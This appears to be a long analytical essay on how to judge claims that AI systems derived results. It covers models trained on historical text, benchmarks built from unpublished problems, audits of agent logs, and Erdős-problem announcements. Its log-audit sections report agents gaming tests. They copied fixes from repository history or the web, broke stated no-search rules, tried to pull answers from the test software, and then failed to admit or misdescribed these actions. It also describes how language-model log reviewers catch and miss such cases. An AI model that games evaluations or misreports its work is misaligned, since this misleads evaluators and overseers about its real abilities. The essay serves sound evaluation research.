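If a model has never read about a discovery, researchers don't need to remove it from the model's memory. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposed collecting everything available before 1905 and asking a machine for a theory at least equivalent to special relativity, without hinting at the answer in the prompt. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has similarly asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

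In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935, but the experiment they report is more modest. They showed the model some short programs in Python, which was created decades after the model's cutoff, and gave it 100 tries at each new programming problem. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model had a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. A modern model of the same design did far better, but its training data included code.

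*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on text from 1700 to 1913. The model has been tested for general ability and for how well it keeps to its cutoff. It assigns lower probability to descriptions of later events than to descriptions of earlier ones, as it should. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. This work is not yet good evidence that a model can, or cannot, make a major discovery from the knowledge of its time.

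Old-text models also have both of the problems that affect unlearning. Modern facts leak in through misdated documents and later editors' introductions. Levine and colleagues call models like theirs "contamination-free by construction", yet theirs contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model in the same family "includes some post-1900 data", which is why its developer trained a separate line without it. Training a model to hold a conversation can introduce more modern material. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge replies at this stage, and an early version of their model began writing in listicles. Luo and colleagues avoided this by allowing only replies made from the words of a source passage written before 1914, plus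 a few function words such as "the".

The larger problem is that removing the modern text also removes much else. Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Training text | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 27.9% |
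| talkie | Up to 1930 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 51.6% |

Some of the questions concern things nobody knew in 1900. But when Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own benchmarks, the gap between talkie and its modern twin only halved. They suspect that poor scans explain part of the rest. They found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power.

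If GPT-1900 failed to find relativity, that would not show that language models can't find it, because GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on these questions and gets only 36.7% right on an easier set, ARC-Easy. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can gather enough historical text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A failure by that model would be more informative, though the model would still be far weaker than the systems people now make claims about.

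### Problems with no published answer

An evaluator can avoid most of this trouble by using a problem whose answer has never been published. The model keeps all its abilities because no answer has to be removed from its memory. First Proof, for example, is a set of 10 problems from mathematicians at Stanford, Columbia and elsewhere. Anthropic (2026) called it a "genuinely held-out test" in a February research roundup. OpenAI claimed to have solved 6 of the problems.

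Testing models on results published after their training ended is an easier substitute for removing answers from their memory. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, asked models for chemical formulas with specified properties and for changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. They counted an output as a discovery when it exactly matched an entry in a test set newer than the model's knowledge. Exact matching makes scoring simple, but it gives no credit for a valid formula that nobody has recorded yet.

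*InquiTree* (2026) found that agents did worse on papers from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, and concluded that the agents lack the "robust extrapolative generalization" that independent discovery requires. But the later papers may also have required recent background knowledge that the models didn't have, which would be another case of removing more than the answer. Some of the cutoff dates were also estimates.

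*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether they can find simple theories that describe them. Because the laws are invented for the test, no book contains them and the evaluator knows them exactly.

I think unpublished problems are a better choice than unlearning for testing most derivation claims. Unlearning requires access to a model's parameters, so outside evaluators cannot use it on closed models, which are the subject of developers' strongest claims. Each result also requires a separate round of training, and Zhao and colleagues had the resources for only one run for each pair of model and algorithm. They conclude that current language models have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms, but they tested unlearned models with only 4 to 12 billion parameters. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that, in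 the same year, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

Unpublished problems are expensive and useful only for a short time, and their answers may also follow easily from published ones. The evaluator therefore still needs to search the literature for closely related results before crediting the model with a derivation.

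## Audits of agent logs in programming and security tests

Unpublished problems are expensive in programming too, so the best-known tests reuse bugs that somebody has already fixed. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent an old version of an open-source program and a description of a fault, then runs automatic tests on the agent's repair. Cybench, a security benchmark, reuses puzzles from past hacking competitions, in which the solver has to break into a program or examine files to find a secret string called a flag. Many of the answers are online, but programmers and security testers routinely look things up, and counting every search as copying would misclassify ordinary work, so the evaluator has to decide which pages an agent may read.

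### Beyond the intention and beyond the real job

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judges solution contamination by the evaluator's intention, but in December 2025 it also named a second condition, that the information must go beyond what the realistic setting would offer. For example, an agent tested on a five-year-old bug can look up the fix if it has access to later code, which a programmer repairing the bug at work couldn't do because the fix wouldn't exist yet.

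The two conditions in this definition usually agree, but sometimes they don't.

| What the agent reads | Did the test's author intend it? | Would someone doing the real job have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A library's documentation | Usually | Yes |
| The later fix of the same bug | No | No |
| A published solution to a competition puzzle | No | No, because a new target has no published solution |
| A published account of a known vulnerability | Often not | Yes |

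The last row matters for CVE-Bench, which asks an agent to attack a server through a publicly known flaw. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* allows an agent to download the target's source code but not to look up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. A real attacker would read both. Under a literal reading of CAISI's definition, looking them up isn't contamination, because the information is available in the realistic setting, but CAISI's rule still forbids it.

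The choice between the two depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent can write an exploit from a short description of a flaw, R excludes published exploits and CAISI's rule is right. If the claim is about how much damage someone could do to an unpatched server with the agent, R includes whatever is online. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, left internet access on in an exercise with seven models to reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

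### CAISI's review of its own logs

CAISI had too many logs to read by hand, so it used three language models to review each one (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The models receive a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, the score, and the intended solution, and each rates any suspected cheating with a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of 5 or more, after people had checked every case in which cheating appeared to succeed. Supplying the intended solution made the models much more reliable. Without it, they had mistaken legitimate solutions for shortcuts on security puzzles, where authors hide flags in many different ways.

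On the 40 Cybench tasks, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded by finding the answer online and one in which o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, where five models each attempted 498 tasks once, o3 solved two tasks after reading a later version of the code. These cases make up 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. Hamin and Edelman present both rates as lower bounds. The rates are averages that include many models with no detected cases. For o3 alone, the rate on SWE-bench Verified was 0.4%.

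CAISI had enabled internet access for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software packages. It had to read other evaluators' posted logs to learn that they ran the benchmark offline, because the documentation did not clearly specify whether internet access should be on or off. Two scores on the same benchmark could therefore support different claims without anyone saying so.

### Claude Opus 4.8 without the web or the repository's history

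Some later models look up fixes far more often. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, tested this on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 longer tasks. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, passed 87.1% of the tasks when it had access to the repository's history and the internet. The model's score fell to 73.0% when Cursor removed the history and blocked the internet except for package downloads. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

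Cursor closed the public web and the repository's history together, so its scores don't show the effect of closing either one alone. According to a language model's review of the logs from all 731 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix on the web in 57% of them and took it from the history in 9%. The web was evidently the main source, but the 14.1-point difference in score can't be divided in the same proportion, because an agent that finds one source closed may turn to the other. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), for example, 24 of 66 audited sessions still fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub after the researchers had removed the history from a set of programming tasks.

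The reviewer also classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs as retrieved. This gives a rough estimate of how many of them depended on the retrieval:

63% of 87.1% ≈ 55 points from retrieved fixes

55 − 14 ≈ 41 points that survived without access

If all the lost passes were among the retrieved ones, the model could still produce about three-quarters of those repairs without looking them up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison. An unnamed frontier model had copied the published fix word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%).

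Chance accounts for little of the loss. Dan and colleagues cite another repair of SWE-Bench Pro, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone should change about as many results in each direction, so it probably explains no more than about 15 of the 186.

### Faulty tasks that only a copied fix could pass

Broken tasks may also explain part of the fall from 87.1% to 73.0%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Dan and colleagues found that the main defect in 141 of the 731 tasks was a hidden test for something the instructions never mentioned, such as an exact name or wording. An agent can fail such a test with a sensible repair but pass it by copying the original fix. Some of the 14.1-point fall therefore probably came from tasks that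 nobody could have solved reliably from the instructions, and 73.0% may understate how well Claude Opus 4.8 repairs bugs unaided.

Restricting access also takes away documentation, but the revised benchmark is good evidence that Cursor's restrictions removed little legitimate help. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 tasks, repaired 391 and blocked all network access except the connection to the model. They also added facts to five instructions, such as the exact version of a required package. Eleven systems then solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and every task was solved by at least one system. So none of these tasks requires a search, and a search ban is a fair condition for testing whether a system can repair such bugs unaided.

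### Progress between models that was partly access

The restrictions affected some models much more than others. Jain gives fuller results for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Open access | Restricted | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
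| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |

Claude Opus 4.8 led the older Claude Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by only 6.0 points under restriction, a loss of about 60% of the apparent progress between the two models. Composer 2.5 went from slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 with open access to 3.6 points behind it under restriction.

The size of the drop also depends on the effort setting. Claude Opus 4.8 lost between 3.8 and 8.2 points at its four lower settings. Jain adds that attempts to find the fix became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, so these drops are specific to a model in a particular set-up. Cursor has a commercial interest here, since it recommends tests built from private code and has one of its own, but it also reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

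### Poolside's attempts to block only the answers

The AI company Poolside had the same problem while training a model. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the model's SWE-Bench Pro score jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. No other benchmark showed a similar jump. The model had been reading the fixes in the repository's history.

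Removing the later history was easy, but separating good searches from bad ones on the open web was harder. Poolside tried blocking GitHub, which worked fairly well for this family of benchmarks. However, parts of the test software needed GitHub to install packages, and programmers have good reasons to read the source code of libraries they depend on. Agents also found reference solutions on other sites. A complete ban on web access would have made some tasks impossible in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. One of those tasks starts from a YouTube video.

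In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to reconstruct a program that renders an image by tracing rays of light. It found a small, well-known renderer on its author's website, which had inspired the task but was not the solution. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill. That seems right if the claim is that the agent can do an engineer's job, but the page contains a large part of the answer if the claim is that the agent can work out ray tracing from first principles.

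### Unstated, stated and enforced rules

An agent breaks no rule by looking up an answer if nobody told it not to. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs for Cybench. Successes that relied on these lookups are still poor evidence of hacking skill. A log audit that uses a single label such as "cheated" does not distinguish breaking a rule from making a result invalid as a measure of skill.

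Rules can also be too broad. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt limited agents to the files and information they had been given, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. An agent that followed the prompt would have worked with less than R, so its failure would have shown little about its capability. CAISI recommends stating every rule the evaluator intends to enforce, and no others. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from CAISI's log reviewers.

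The best evidence on the effect of stating a rule comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode. The researchers ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, with web search available and three versions of the instructions. The first version had no rule about looking up answers. The second told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the flag or a solution. The third, the severe version, listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them meant automatic failure. A language model, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer then checked the logs for attempts at disallowed actions, including searching for answers and reading the flag from the test's own files.

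| Instructions | Runs with a disallowed attempt | Passed | Passed with no disallowed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Rule stated | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe version | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The two lower pass rates can be calculated from the published counts. The middle row covers 21 models because it leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most of its runs under that instruction without doing anything.

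Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap in the top row to cheating and calculate that some scores were inflated up to fivefold. Their calculation assumes that a model could not have solved a puzzle if it looked for the answer. In the middle row, after the researchers stated the rule, models passed 36.0% of the tasks with no disallowed attempt, which suggests that many of them could solve puzzles they had previously looked up. Compared with the 34.4% to 36.0% that models scored under a rule, the original 41.5% was too high by about 5.5 to 7 points, less than half the published gap.

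The difference is clearest for Claude Opus 4.8. With no rule, it passed 19 of the 23 tasks but only 8 cleanly, which Kouremetis and colleagues call 2.4-fold inflation. With the rule stated, it passed 20, all cleanly. Its original score was therefore a fair estimate of its ability, even though the logs from that run were poor evidence that it had that ability.

Under the severe version, the same model passed only 14 tasks. Each model attempted each task once under each instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can move a model's total by about four tasks, so the fall of six may be real. One possible reason is that a long list of prohibitions also deters the model from taking legitimate steps. But across all the models, the severe version reduced clean passes very little.

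Models sometimes break a rule even when it is stated. Eight of the 22 models still had at least one pass with a disallowed attempt under the severe version. Poolside also found that adding an instruction against copying solutions reduced copying by its model but did not end it. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if violations are rare, and automatically marking them as failures if violations are common. The Dreadnode figures are a reason to state the rule first. An evaluator who gave no rule and then marked every lookup as a failure would have reported 26.1%, well below what the same models achieved once told to solve the puzzles themselves.

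### Attempts in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited, and if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. All the models that AISI checked in its security tests attempted to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, based on 475 runs per model.

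| Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures include searches for solutions, attacks on systems outside the task, and attempts to extract the answer from the testing software, so they don't measure how often models successfully copied an answer. AISI manually reviews the logs behind its published capability results and knows of no case in which a model cheated successfully without being caught, so its study has no inflated pass rate to compare with a corrected one.

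Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the log. Models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They sometimes acknowledged the action but said it was permitted, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often did not mention the shortcut.

### Why the rates differ so widely

The audits have produced rates from 0.1% to 63%, partly because they count different things.

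| Audit | Test | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | Successes after reading later code | 0.1% of runs |
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench | Successes with an answer found online | 0.3% of runs |
| Dan and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 with the network open | Any contact with a site that hosts code | 5.0% of runs |
| AISI | Its own security tests | Any attempt outside the scope or rules | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs |
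| Kouremetis and colleagues | Cybench, no rule | Passes with any disallowed attempt | 37.1% of passes |
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | Passes that retrieved the fix | 63% of passes |

The rates differ less when they share a denominator. The 37.1% in the Dreadnode study is 78 of 210 passes, or 15.4% of all 506 runs with no rule. That is still about fifty times CAISI's rate on the same benchmark. Kouremetis and colleagues use a looser criterion. They count any query that names the competition, even if the search finds nothing useful, so a pass after a fruitless search is recorded as cheated. Their models also had dedicated search tools, whereas CAISI found agents reaching the web through general programming tools. Most of CAISI's models were older and less skilled at using tools. An earlier audit that Kouremetis and colleagues cite counted only confirmed cases and found 16 among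 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%.

Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 57% of Cursor's runs, while Claude Opus 5 contacted a code-hosting site in 5.0% of the runs that Dan and colleagues examined. The different criteria can't explain this gap, because contacting a site is the broader one. The models, prompts and benchmark versions all differed, and nobody has tested which of these caused the gap. A rate from one audit is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another model, or even for the same model under new instructions.

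The reviewers also make mistakes. Dreadnode's language-model judge, which was also one of the 22 models under test, tended to overlook signs of copying in logs of more than 100 messages, and the average log had about 111, so the researchers added the pattern-matching program. For the judge's accuracy, they relied on figures from a related study instead of testing it on a separate set of logs. Adams and colleagues note that a judge with a list of known shortcuts will catch only those shortcuts, so Poolside's staff keep reading samples themselves.

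Even a perfect reviewer of the logs could not detect that a model had remembered a fix. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The fixes in SWE-Bench Pro are also public, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes predate the models tested. Claude Opus 5's 99.4% with the network closed is strong evidence that it can repair these bugs without looking anything up, but weaker evidence that it worked out the repairs rather than remembering them.

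## Cases from mathematics and science: found, rediscovered or derived

The evaluator in a bug-fixing test knows that a fix exists and where to find it, but a solution in mathematics can be in print without anyone knowing that it answers the question. It may be a passing remark in a paper on another subject, written in terms that a search for the question would miss. So when an AI system answers a question that specialists believed to be unsolved, it may have found a published answer, rediscovered one by its own reasoning, or derived something new. Some announcements of AI results have confused these three cases.

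Most of the best-documented cases involve problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who scattered more than a thousand of them through papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. By August 2026 the site contained 1,217 problems, 652 of them listed as open.

### Ten problems that only looked unsolved

On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He added that it had just "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), the mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president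 for science, next announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. He later deleted the post.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about that solved the problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it".

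Weil's post wrongly called the ten problems "previously unsolved", when they had only been listed as open. The phrase "found solutions" made the error easy to miss, because "found" can mean either working out a proof or locating an existing one. The Decoder criticised Bubeck for using the same phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

The ten papers were good evidence that GPT-5 can search the mathematical literature. A problem usually stays open on Bloom's site only after at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution without finding one, so the model had found what a specialist had missed. It also had to recognise that a theorem stated in other terms settled the question. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, considered literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. A list of ten successes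 doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because it leaves out the problems for which a search found nothing. It does show an ability that a test without search would have hidden.

The same ten papers were no evidence that GPT-5 could have worked out the proofs. OpenAI's staff had run a reasonable test of research ability, but Weil reported the result as if GPT-5 had derived them.

### From 700 open problems to 13 answers

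Two months later, a team led by Google DeepMind tried every problem that Bloom's site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes how the team gave 700 problems to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, and then filtered its responses.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
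| Responses that Aletheia's own checking component judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Candidates left after mathematicians had quickly removed incorrect ones | 27 |
| Correct answers to the problem as intended | 13 |

The team could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212 responses, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 solved a version of the problem that Erdős could not have meant, often a trivial one. Some of these misreadings came from errors in the website's wording or in Erdős's own.

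A response counted as correct whether Aletheia used a published solution or produced its own argument, so the team then sorted the 13 answers by source.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first correct solution the team knew of | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Gave the first known solution to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Gave a correct solution, after which people found another in print | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
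| Literature identification | Pointed to a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Feng and colleagues claim novelty only for the four problems in the first two rows. The October announcement did not sort its results this way. The five literature identifications and the rediscoveries contain no new results, but the identifications are evidence that Aletheia can find existing solutions, and the rediscoveries may be evidence that it can derive solutions.

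At one stage the team counted nine new solutions. That number fell as they searched the literature themselves, again when outside experts read the solutions, and again after publication. The January 2026 version of the paper listed problem 935 among the partial solutions, but the version of 5 February classifies it as a rediscovery, which changes the totals from five new answers and eight old ones to four new and nine old. All the reductions came from earlier work found in the literature rather than from errors in the mathematics.

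Further searching can move an answer from "new" to "old" but hardly ever the other way, so Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that people had discovered all the remaining solutions years earlier but considered them too unimportant to publish.

### A counterexample made from powers of 2 and 3

Problem 654 concerns n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle. Erdős asked whether one of the points must have almost n different distances to the others, with a shortfall that becomes a negligible share of n as n grows. Aletheia answered no and described an arrangement in which every point has fewer than 3n/4 different distances to the others.

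Half of the points lie on the vertical axis, at heights 3¹⁰, 3¹¹, 3¹² and so on, and at the negatives of these values. The other half lie on the horizontal axis, at 2¹⁰, 2¹¹, 2¹² and so on, and at their negatives. If m powers of each number are used, each axis has 2m points, and there are n = 4m points in total.

**No four points lie on a circle.** A circle crosses a straight line at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would have to pass through two on each axis. By a theorem from school geometry, the product of the two vertical points' distances from the crossing point of the axes would then equal the product of the two horizontal points' distances. One product is a power of 3 and the other is a power of 2, and they can't be equal because both exponents are at least 20.

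**Every point has few different distances.** A point on the vertical axis is equally far from each point on the right and the matching point on the left, so the 2m points on the horizontal axis give only m different distances. The other points on the vertical axis add at most 2m − 1 more. The total is at most 3m − 1, which is less than three-quarters of 4m. The same count works for a point on the horizontal axis.

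This is a derivation, because every step follows from the question and school mathematics. The key idea is to combine a mirror-symmetric arrangement, which repeats distances, with two prime numbers, which rule out circles. Aletheia also proved at some length that a point's distances to one axis never equal its distances to the other, which the bound doesn't need because any coincidence would only lower the count. A published proof would probably have omitted this step, so its presence is slight evidence that Aletheia wasn't following one.

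The achievement is still modest. Erdős had called the conjecture perhaps too optimistic. In earlier papers he had asked the question with the added condition that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's attempt at that version was wrong, so the team counts its answer as partial. The team's experts thought that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

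### Unattributed reproduction

For the four rediscoveries, Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure that it had not taken its solution directly from the published one. They accept that Aletheia could still have absorbed the solution in training or picked it up from an intermediate source. They use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model reproduces published work it learned in training without crediting it.

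Copying from memory leaves no record, so readers can't tell from the log whom to credit, and a model without a search tool can't look for the source even if asked. A search ban removes one way of copying, but it makes attribution harder because it also removes the easiest way to discover that a result is someone else's.

Memory is a more likely explanation for some rediscoveries than for others. Aletheia answered problem 397 with a simple counterexample, and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's system Aristotle later produced the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems may have learned the solution from competition material, but the counterexample is simple enough that each could have found it independently.

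Problem 1089 is harder to explain in this way. A 1981 paper answers it in a passing remark, apparently written without the knowledge that it settled an Erdős problem. The remark may have been in a model's training data, but probably no text there connected it with the problem. Another group's AI solved problem 281 with a different argument from the one in the published solution, so copying is unlikely, although the result is just as old.

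Aletheia's solution to problem 652 relies on a theorem by János Pach and Micha Sharir about how often points and curves can meet. Aletheia gave the wrong year for the theorem and the wrong exponents in its formula, which looks more like faulty recall than copying from a source. A solution can use remembered theorems and still count as derived, but Feng and colleagues point out that the answer to problem 652 follows immediately from this theorem, so little was left to derive.

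### Why "derived" and "new" need opposite conditions

Banning search during a run helps establish whether a system derived a result, because that depends on what the system had seen. It does not help establish whether the result is new, which depends on what anyone has published.

A claim of novelty needs a thorough literature search. Feng and colleagues found this harder than checking the proofs, and the slowest part of their project was finding out whether solutions were already in print and whether they answered the intended question. Proof checkers such as Lean don't help with this, because they accept old proofs as readily as new ones. The ten papers GPT-5 found suggest that AI systems are among the best tools for this kind of search, so a project that bans search throughout loses one of its best ways to check novelty.

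An evaluator can satisfy both conditions by having one system solve the problem without search, and then having a specialist or another system search for earlier versions of the proof. The finished proof also makes the search easier, because it contains terms that the original question did not.

A literature search for earlier work also affects the claim that the model derived its solution. If it turns up a solution published before the model's training cutoff, the model may have remembered that solution, whether or not it had web access. If it turns up nothing, the model is unlikely to have copied a complete solution, even with access to the whole web. Banning web access therefore matters most when a solution has already been published, and with an "open" problem the evaluator may not learn this until after the run.

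Without a literature search, a known result can be mistaken for a new one, as happened with Erdős Problem 333. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at the University of Cambridge, posted a proof that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. He believed it was the first time a language model had, on its own, solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved before. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out within a few hours that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to put "greater focus on literature search".

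Aletheia had already identified the published solution in DeepMind's December run. The same problem was therefore a literature identification for Aletheia and, at best, a rediscovery for the other system. The four categories describe what happened in a run, so nobody can assign a problem to one in advance.

We should also expect many false claims of novelty, because the open problems that are easiest for a system to solve tend to be the ones somebody is most likely to have solved already, perhaps without realizing it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, and that their difficulty mattered little.

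### Erdős results in 2026

Barreto and Price were more successful with problem 728, which concerns divisibility. By 4 January 2026 they had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro. They used Aristotle to check its logic, and nobody could find an earlier proof. But Barreto, who is also one of DeepMind's co-authors, stresses that the model's arguments for this problem and three others closely follow earlier human work. The solution to 728 seems to draw on ideas of the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

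Barreto and Price also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. This doesn't weaken a claim that the model derived the proof, because making a problem seem easier reveals none of its proof. But the effect of wording does make failure under one prompt weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

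In May, a DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, so the proofs were not in doubt, but the count of problems was. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that the 353 items were formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine statements the agent resolved belong to seven problems, four of which it resolved unambiguously. For the other three, it settled some of the parts, a variant, or one of several possible readings.

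On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The case for novelty is much stronger here, whether or not the model could search. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades and generally believed it was true, so a published counterexample would have been famous. The proof also used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers of Cambridge and the Collège de France wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that".

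Follow-up work by other mathematicians is further evidence that the method was new. They substantially improved the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. If the approach had been well known, someone would probably have tried it on these questions before.

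On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from its then-unreleased Astra model, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results. This makes it hard to tell what information a model had while it worked. For a famous problem, the missing information does little to weaken a claim of novelty or derivation, since there was no complete solution to copy. It matters more for a claim that the model supplied the key idea unaided, because a search might have led it to a paper that suggests the approach. For an obscure problem, it matters for all three claims.

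### Tests that disclose their conditions

Two projects, both with published rules about search, have tried to make such results more reliable. First Proof uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, and FrontierMath Erdős uses unsolved problems.

| Test | Could the system search? | What if an answer was already in print? |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, first batch (February 2026) | Yes, without restriction; the organisers also tried a prompt asking the model not to | They dropped a question if trial runs revealed an earlier answer; there was no formal scoring |
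| First Proof, second batch (June 2026) | Limited access, for example to download papers | They dropped problems that followed quickly from published work; a correct proof passed however poor its citations |
| FrontierMath Erdős (August 2026) | No network, but an offline collection of papers up to 2022 | Any valid proof passes; later comparisons can leave out problems solved before a model's training ended |

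These rules follow from the choice of problems. If no solution has been published, search can supply background but not the answer, and allowing it brings the test closer to real research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) give this reason for allowing search in *First Proof*. They observe that modern systems search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether a system has solved a problem or found an existing solution, and that using problems with unpublished answers is the way to separate the two.

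### First Proof's first batch

The separation was not complete. The organisers ran their ten questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think before releasing the answers, and the question writers commented on the best attempts. Three of those comments show how published work can get into such a test.

Martin Hairer's question came from mathematical physics, and he had earlier posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of the proof. GPT-5.2 Pro quoted the note and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof. A grader checking only the final answer would have marked the model's conclusion correct. First Proof required a complete proof, so finding the sketch helped the model little. Requiring the full argument therefore gives partial protection against leaks, though it fails if the full argument is online.

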